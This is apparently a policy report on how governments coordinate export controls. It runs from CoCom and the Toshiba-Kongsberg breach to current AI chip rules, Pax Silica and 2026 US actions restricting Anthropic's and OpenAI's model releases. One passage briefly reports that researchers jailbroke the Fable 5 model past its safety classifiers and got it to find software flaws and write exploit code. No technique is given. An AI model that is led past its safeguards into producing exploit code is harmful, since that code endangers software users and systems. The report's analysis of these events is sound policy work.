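In 1949 Britain and France began negotiating a common list of goods that Western Europe would not sell to the Soviet bloc. American officials wanted the British to lead, because they thought this would make other Europeans more likely to join. By January 1950 the United States and eight European countries had agreed on lists and set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It met in Paris and eventually had seventeen members, including Japan.

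CoCom had no binding agreement and no means of punishing anyone. Its members agreed unanimously on what to restrict, and each government then wrote the restrictions into its own law and enforced them on its own firms. A member that wanted to sell one of the most sensitive items to a communist country had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. The United States' partners noticed that it requested the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes. According to Casey (2023) in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, the main benefit was that each government knew what the others would refuse to sell. Each therefore had less reason to fear that another member would secretly take the business.

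Member governments kept CoCom's existence secret for its first three years. Several European governments might have been unable to join publicly because of opposition at home, and secrecy also let them deny involvement if the Soviet Union threatened to retaliate. The US government revealed the committee in 1953 to answer complaints from members of Congress that the European allies were not restricting their trade.

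CoCom's members never published their lists of restricted goods, even though the group lasted another four decades. But each government had to tell its companies what they could not sell, so researchers reconstructed the lists by comparing the national rules. If governments secretly agreed on limits for AI chips, researchers could reconstruct those limits in the same way once exporters received instructions.

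The restrictions also changed with politics. They were broad during the Korean War, narrower from the mid-1950s, and looser in the 1970s, when members requested thousands of exceptions a year. In one case the United States approved the sale to the Soviet Union of precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. For some technologies, a smaller group agreed on stricter limits than CoCom required, as the United States and Japan, later joined by Canada, did for supercomputers from 1984.

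### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025).

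Both exporting governments had inaccurate records of the sale. The Norwegian trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* adds that the suppliers kept updating the software at Soviet sites until 1984. CoCom had no system for checking where equipment went after a sale.

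The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. In December 1985 a whistleblower named Kumagai, who worked for the trading company Wako Koeki, wrote to CoCom about the sale. The sale became a public scandal only in 1987. According to Lind and Mastanduno, American intelligence analysts noticed the new propellers that year, and an investigation traced them to the two companies.

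Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios outside the Capitol. According to Marks's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years in 1988, and one estimate put the cost of tracking the quieter Soviet submarines at up to $8 billion. The response was unusual, and far stronger than it had been when smugglers diverted semiconductor equipment and a powerful computer that helped Soviet weapons designers.

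CoCom ended on March 31, 1994. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and many members saw CoCom as an obstacle to trade with Russia. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, operates publicly and includes Russia, and no member can veto another's exports.

### Did CoCom work?

Marks argues that export controls were critical to winning the Cold War, and perhaps decisive alongside NATO. His evidence is that Russia after 1989 looked more like early-1950s America than like the modern West. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom worked, despite poor enforcement.

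Lind and Mastanduno are much more sceptical, emphasising how much the Soviet Union obtained anyway. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. Controls also damaged alliances. When Washington tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the firms to ignore the embargo.

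In their view, the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its planned economy used technology badly. Factory managers risked missing their quotas if they stopped production to install new equipment. Galeev and Sastry found something similar in Soviet archives: a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Olympic committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer.

This explanation weakens Marks's evidence, because a planned economy might have left Russia looking just as dated without any embargo, but it does not show that the controls were useless. Lind and Mastanduno themselves cite a detailed study which found that the embargo "probably" constrained Soviet military development, and a former Pentagon official who credited controls with contributing to a lead of two to five years in electronics. CoCom probably delayed the Soviet Union somewhat, though nobody can say by how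 long. A delay of a few years could matter more in AI than it did in machine tools. But Chinese companies are far better than Soviet ones were at absorbing foreign technology, so the same restrictions might cause a shorter delay now.

### Uranium, machine tools and AI chips

| | Uranium ore, 1940s | Machine tools, Cold War | AI chips, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | One mine provided most American imports, but poorer ore was widespread | Firms in several allied countries | A few designers; TSMC makes nearly all |
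| Substitutes | Poorer ore, at much higher cost | Similar machines from other countries | More of a weaker chip, rented computing time, Chinese chips |
| Civilian demand | Very little | Large, though little of it from the Soviet bloc | Most of the market, with large demand in China |
| Dependence on private firms | One mining company, selling to governments | Many toolmakers looking for orders | A few chipmakers, and the cloud companies that buy from them |

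Advanced chips are easier to control than machine tools were because there are so few suppliers. They may even be easier to control than uranium, since a country can mine ore at home but cannot quickly build its own equivalent of TSMC. Substitutes still weaken the restriction. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese firm could match 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips with 3,000 or more of the H800, a version with reduced performance. Using more chips takes more money and electricity, much as using poor ore did for the Soviet Union.

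The biggest difference with AI chips is civilian demand. The Trust could buy up uranium because hardly anyone else wanted it. A million H100s at their release price would cost $34 billion, far too much to pass through a general's bank account, and the government would be taking them from companies it wants to succeed. Lost sales also matter more than they did under CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A government that wanted to limit chip sales would need cooperation from companies that had a great deal to lose and would want to know the reason.

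### Could a large arrangement over AI stay hidden?

The public learned of both the Belgian deal and CoCom within about three years, but the prices and lists stayed secret for much longer. Two cases are too few to show how long such arrangements usually stay secret, especially since nobody can count those that were never revealed. How these two became known is more useful for thinking about AI.

Belgian executives inferred the uranium deal from ordinary knowledge of their economy, and outsiders now have far more information, including customs records and company accounts that show much about where chips go. If four governments secretly divided the world's chip supply, customers would notice delayed orders, and sales staff at several companies would need instructions. Such a quota would probably become known within a few years, perhaps much sooner. A private request to three developers to delay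 a model might stay hidden indefinitely, because it could involve only a few dozen people and no movement of goods.

Legislators were the other main route by which these arrangements came to light. Congress learned of the Belgian agreements partly because the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to report them, and it learned of CoCom by complaining that allies were doing too little. The country an arrangement is aimed at may find out before either legislators or the public, as Maclean's position in Washington suggests.

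Finding no evidence of a secret arrangement is a stronger reason to doubt it if the arrangement would probably have been exposed. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that governments have a secret deal. If such a deal had an 80% chance of coming to light by now, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 5%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. (Both figures assume that there would be no false evidence if no deal existed.) A lack of evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt a worldwide chip quota, which would be hard to hide, but a very weak reason to doubt an understanding between a few officials.

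Groves told the Combined Policy Committee in December 1945 that there was no evidence of high-grade uranium deposits in the Soviet Union. That was accurate, but Soviet security was so tight that the Americans would probably have heard nothing even if such deposits existed. The committee had treated its own uranium contracts as top secret and would not have expected Moscow to learn of them from public sources.

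## How do governments coordinate access to AI chips today?

Most of the rules on who can buy AI chips are public, unlike the uranium contracts of the 1940s. The talks behind the rules are much harder to see, so when two countries restrict the same product, outsiders often cannot tell whether the governments made a deal or one pressured the other.

The United States began the current controls on its own in October 2022, when it barred sales of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China and restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Sellers can still apply for a licence, but officials start from a presumption of refusal. American firms do not make every machine a chip factory needs, so the Dutch firm ASML and its Japanese counterparts could have gone on selling theirs. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes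 an American official who conceded that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

### How an American rule reaches a foreign factory

The US government's most forceful tool is its claim of authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, such goods can need an American licence if their maker used American technology or software, or equipment derived from either. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, extended this claim in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule can now cover a foreign chipmaking machine that contains any American-origin chips. BIS counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, which CSIS takes to include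 effectively every chip.

American rules limit the products, including high-bandwidth memory, that South Korean companies can ship to China from their own factories. The US government has offered a possible exemption if South Korea adopts equivalent controls. The Korean government would then issue the licences itself, but it would have to refuse much the same sales. A company that defies the US Bureau of Industry and Security risks being put on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell to it.

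The United States can also ask allies to write their own rules, while China presses them not to. In March 2022, China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that aligning with the United States would "not be without consequences".

An ally that agrees to export controls has to act largely outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's public successor. Adding an item to Wassenaar's list requires every member's consent, including Russia's, and can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular country. Like-minded governments have sometimes agreed on common controls informally, without Russia, an approach officials call "Wassenaar minus one". As under CoCom, each government then issues the controls as national law.

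### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached an understanding that the Dutch and Japanese governments would join the United States in restricting exports of advanced chipmaking machines. The three governments have not published a joint text, and CSIS still refers to a "reported" deal.

The national rules that followed are public. Japan and the Netherlands both announced their plans in March 2023. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require export licences for 23 types of equipment, and began enforcement in July. The Dutch government issued a regulation in June and enforced it from September, under an article of EU law that lets member states control exports of unlisted goods for public security reasons. Neither country limited its rules to China.

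Some of what the deal left out became known before either announcement. In February 2023 Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee that Dutch and Japanese citizens would remain free to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, while Americans could not. The allies also would not restrict Chinese companies by name or specifically control exports that help China build its own chipmaking machines. Reuters later reported that Japan would not presume that exports should be refused, so countries could have made different decisions even if their lists of machines were identical.

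It is still unclear whether the three governments wrote anything down, what Washington offered or threatened, and whether they agreed on how strictly to judge applications. Coordination is very likely, because both allies announced controls on similar machines in the same month, five months after the United States did. But Washington could have got the same result by pressing each ally separately. If the understanding was non-binding, the Case-Zablocki Act did not yet entitle Congress to see any text.

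China bought more chipmaking equipment in the months between the announcements and enforcement. Its imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. When governments need public regulations to carry out a private agreement, the country they are targeting has time to stock up.

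### Which allies have the legal power to follow?

CSIS compared American powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its survey covers the period up to about January 2025.

| American power | What the allies can do |
|---|---|
| Require licences for listed goods | All the governments can do this for advanced chips and chipmaking machines; in the EU, the power belongs to member states |
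| Restrict named companies | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can, within narrower limits; EU countries have to use sanctions law |
| Restrict unlisted goods because of their intended use | Mostly only for weapons of mass destruction and military uses, though EU law may allow more |
| Stop citizens from helping a foreign chip factory | Export law covers only weapons of mass destruction; South Korea and Taiwan use other laws |
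| Control goods made abroad | None has a real equivalent |

Companies can avoid export controls that don't cover foreign production. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese suppliers then moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal and defeated much of the licences' purpose. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could try something similar, although the American rule might still cover its machines.

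Legal power only partly explains why allies have been cautious. Japan acted under a law that was then 74 years old, so it could presumably have acted sooner had it wanted to. According to CSIS, no ally had restricted Chinese AI or chip companies by name, "at least not publicly". China has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020 and can now restrict named companies, and some foreign-made goods, much as the United States does. An ally that joins American controls has to consider that China might use those powers against its firms.

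An allied government with its own licensing law can block exports that Washington would allow. It has much less freedom to permit exports that Washington forbids, because the US foreign direct product rule can apply to goods made abroad with US technology.

### Selling H200 chips to China

In December 2025 the United States loosened its own controls when it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about the same peak processing power as the H100. In the same week, it launched Pax Silica, a coalition to protect AI supply chains. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* criticised the mismatch between the H200 decision and the stakes officials described at the launch.

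By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report cited in Turner's newsletter essay *Pax Silica*. Deliveries were still unresolved as of May 14. Obstacles included American licence conditions and Beijing's pressure on companies to depend less on foreign chips.

A large sale therefore needed Washington's permission to export and, in practice, Beijing's tolerance of the purchase. Both governments were limiting the flow of chips, but this was not mutual restraint. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and nothing suggests that it would have eased its pressure in return for an American concession on AI.

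The decision also shows how little formal say allies have. Under CoCom, any member could have vetoed such a sale. The Netherlands and Japan had accepted limits on their own makers of chipmaking tools, but American law gave them no vote on whether Nvidia could sell finished chips to the same country.

### The rule of November 16, 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted more than a hundred countries into tiers and capped the number of AI chips that many of them could buy without American approval. Foreign governments and chipmakers objected strongly, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement.

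BIS released the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on to prohibited users. BIS can add more countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only companies the United States has approved in advance.

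Companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries, do not need the new licence to receive chips in the five countries. Instead, the supplier has to send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). There is a reasonable security argument for this exemption, since American officials can question and punish an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, because a Malaysian company building a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur has to wait for US permission to receive the chips, while Microsoft does not.

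The rule also covers computing power rented anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the H100's release price, these would cost about $25.5 million. Frontier training runs use far more chips, so the rule will apply to many customers who are nowhere near the frontier. American cloud companies are not exempt from this part of the rule.

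The rule can also cover chips already in use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator must get authorisation if it later starts providing restricted customers with computing power above the threshold. Operators that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a given export. The general rule is public, but outsiders may not know who has received such a letter.

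The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's lawyers therefore question whether existing law supports the whole rule. A successful challenge could leave the United States with control over chip shipments but much less control over how the chips are used in foreign data centres.

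Other governments had no formal part in the rule, but it puts pressure on them. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Just before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help American enforcement. Malaysia may have acted because of pressure, because of a private understanding, or because it wanted to know what its data centres were doing. The announcement alone is not enough to tell which.

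### What Pax Silica's members have signed

Counts of Pax Silica's members differ, partly because the group keeps growing and has produced several documents. In June 2026, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported 22 signatories, while Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, put the number at 24 in an interview in The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The commitments in the table come from official texts. The August figure comes from *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the think tank ITIF.

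| Document | Signatories | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Deepen economic partnership; cooperate on investment security and on enforcing each country's own technology controls |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Support "pro-innovation" regulation; plan joint research and investment; explore exporting AI technology together |
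| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Share an understanding of what needs protection; set up working groups |

Pax Silica's seven founding signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, according to its notice *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

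The June statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is about building AI faster. Its signatories "plan", "aim" and "endeavor" to attract investment and widen access to compute, and it sets no limits on what anyone may build or buy.

The same founding seven signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's announcement and the full text. The signatories agreed to protect "sensitive technologies", which cover goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile power a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. They also agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy supplies and data networks. The text uses the term "super intelligence" throughout. According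 to a footnote, some participants understand this as "artificial intelligence".

The State Department proposed five working groups. They would deal with:

- pro-innovation policy
- the use of AI in key industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience

None has the job of dividing up chips or limiting how fast AI advances. The declaration is a political statement with no legal force. It sets no deadlines or penalties, doesn't require signatories to change their laws, and doesn't give anyone a right to buy chips.

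### Is it a useful first step?

Supporters can fairly say that governments need to agree on what they are protecting before they can protect it together. Allied export laws differ considerably, and common definitions could make later controls easier to match. *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, an article in the Italian technology publication Key4biz, describes a real though limited benefit for Europe in sharing information and preparing for disrupted supplies. CoCom had no treaty either, but it still got governments to restrict their own companies.

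The group also has money and industrial capacity behind its statement of principles. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds and that others bring chip factories or minerals. Helberg points to practical projects, including $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama, but ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible outcomes and argues that the effort will weaken unless partners get clear benefits.

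Critics object that the declaration is not binding. Key4biz adds that a broad definition of sensitive technology, with the working rules to come later, could leave European governments enforcing restrictions that mainly reflect American priorities, with no guarantee of chips, investment or data centres in return. The European Commission had already expressed reservations about the vague definitions and the possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. As of mid-November it had not signed the San Francisco text, although an Italian newspaper expected it to do so within days, along with the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden.

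The declaration creates little dependence because signatories give up nothing by signing. European and Asian governments depend on the United States mainly because American companies design the chips and own most of the computing power. But critics are right that membership has so far given little protection. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed on November 15, and the new American rule put licence requirements on chips going to both. Israel also signed, but the rule keeps Israeli chip designers from qualifying as "authorized", so those without prior approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

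Several members are also pursuing ties with China. Shortly after the signing, Australia agreed to hold talks with Beijing on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. In July 2026, China launched a rival organisation, which Kazakhstan has joined while remaining in Pax Silica. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to the Chinese-led group and are also on the new American licence list. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

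What Pax Silica's working groups produce will be a better measure of its value than the number of members. If they produced a shared list of controlled goods, or an exemption for countries that guard their chips well, the members' coordination would change who gets computing power. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, were not among the ten that signed in November, so any such list would still need their governments' agreement.

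### One chip order, from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 2,000 H200s for a data centre in Johor. Long before that order, ASML ships machines to TSMC's factory in Taiwan. The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines its regulation covers, but has no say over the individual chips they make.

TSMC then makes the processors, and another company may package them with memory. At this stage, manufacturers and packagers already need an American licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. This requirement should not be a problem for Nvidia, but it would be for an Israeli start-up without approval. Taiwan could impose its own licence requirement on the finished chips, but it cannot waive the American one.

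The supplier next asks BIS for a licence to ship the chips to Malaysia. BIS can examine the buyer, its owners and its expected customers before deciding. The Malaysian government has no vote. If the buyer were an American cloud company, the supplier would skip the licence application and list the chips in a monthly report instead.

Once the chips reach Johor, Malaysian officials should be able to see import figures and the data centre's electricity use, if the promised disclosure rules work. From these, officials could tell how many chips there are and whether they are probably running, but not who is renting them.

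Now suppose a Shanghai company asks to rent 1,000 of the chips. That is above the threshold, so the data centre needs an American licence. It would not need one to rent out 700, unless the company also rented 100 at a linked site in Thailand, because BIS adds linked sites together. Using a Malaysian middleman would not avoid the rule, which also covers computing that a middleman uses to train models for a Chinese company. One exception is computing used only to recommend products or content to users, which requires a report to BIS but no licence.

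BIS makes nearly all the decisions in this chain, but it relies on records held by others. The supplier has to obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre withholds that evidence, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Dutch officials know about the machines, Taiwanese officials about exports, and Malaysian officials about imports and power, but no government automatically sees the whole route. Partners could therefore contribute a great deal by comparing records quietly, without a new public rule.

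### Joint steering or American policy?

The controls on chipmaking machines are arguably the strongest example of joint steering. The Netherlands and Japan adopted only part of the American policy, used their own laws and kept their own licensing decisions. Without their controls, China could have kept buying machines that American companies were no longer allowed to sell.

Control over AI chips is mostly American policy, which other governments accept, help enforce or try to soften. The United States acted alone in opening H200 sales to China and in choosing the five countries in the November rule. Pax Silica is more of a joint effort, but its members have mainly agreed to build more and have not changed who decides on access.

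Other governments still have some influence, because the United States wants their cooperation and its companies want their business. Foreign complaints helped to end the Diffusion Rule, which the United States had written alone, but they did not give other governments a role in writing the next policy.

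## How do governments influence which AI models are released, and to whom?

Chip licences influence which models developers can build in the years ahead. In June 2026 the US government applied the law behind these licences to two models that the American developer Anthropic had already released, and customers worldwide lost access to both within hours. Two weeks later it asked another developer, OpenAI, to hold back a new model, and OpenAI did so.

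### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human specialist. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

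Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly said Anthropic had refused to either fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

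On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

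### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 15, senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department. Reuters obtained the letter that day and reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, after its text had stayed private for four days.

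On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

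On June 26, Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, letting Anthropic provide Mythos without a licence to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex. The annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters figure repeated by the news site The State of AI. Fable remained restricted. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

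The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to a Reuters account in DW.

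Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

### Why the letter needed no new rule

BIS, which runs US export controls, usually restricts a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, but it can also restrict one company's exports by sending it an is-informed letter. The regulations already forbid companies from exporting without a licence when they know the export is for certain military or intelligence purposes. They also let BIS tell a company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of being used for those purposes. The company then needs a licence for that export, and if it exports without one, it cannot claim it did not know about the risk.

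BIS can send these letters without publishing a draft or inviting comments, because the regulation that authorizes them is already public. It had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, where a company could comply by not shipping a product. When BIS applied such a letter to an online service with users in nearly every country, it shut down the service in the United States as well.

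According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on the rule on military intelligence and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

### Is using a model an export?

If a US company reveals controlled technology to a French engineer in California, even in conversation, American law treats that as an export to France. The legal term for revealing the technology is "release", and the main doubt about Lutnick's letter is whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing it.

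Fable's users see its answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The rules on "deemed exports" also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The doubts about BIS's later rule on rented computing power apply here too, since the pending bill on remote access would be unnecessary if BIS could already regulate such access.

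The government's best argument that giving a foreign developer access to a model counts as a release may be that the developer could distil it. The Harvard Law Review responds that if sharing object code is not a release just because someone could reconstruct the source code from it, giving access to a model should not be a release just because someone could distil the model.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might count as technology, which the rules define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. That would justify stopping dangerous answers. But to justify stopping every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

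The order was also much broader than the risk it cited. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also stopped people from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant working on a spreadsheet, from using Fable. Officials could reply that Anthropic had no quick way to tell that accountant from a Chinese officer using a Canadian account. Still, Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person.

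The House members also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 law's steps for identifying an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the controls plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so a court may never rule on that authority. Anthropic was facing criminal penalties and losing business every day, so it had a strong reason to negotiate whatever its chances in court. An is-informed letter can therefore change what a company does even if its legal basis is weak.

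### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, after the company had been showing it to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24.

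Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model became available to the public on July 9.

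| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | Letter under export law | Request from the White House |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access at first | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 20 approved companies |
| Known legal penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Public access | Fable unavailable for 19 days | Delayed by 13 days after the limited release |

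OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously, even if nobody threatened it. By the time it agreed, its main rival had reportedly turned down a similar request and lost its newest products, and Altman had just spoken to the official who signed the order behind that loss. A White House official told Axios, for *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. No public document contradicts the official's account.

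### What the executive order says

Both cases happened while officials were still working out how to implement the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump had signed on June 2. Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to create two things.

A classified process measures how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which are "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access before anyone else, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

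The government can have access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases it to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before its public release. A developer that followed the whole process could therefore delay its public release by more than a month.

The section also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House official cited this as proof that OpenAI needed no permission. But the wording limits only what officials may do under this section of the order, not the powers that Congress gave them elsewhere. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

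Officials finished the framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Companies had suggested changes to a draft, but nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the final version at the meeting where they saw it. They have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). People briefed on the meetings said the framework covers only state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". It excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know who the trusted partners were.

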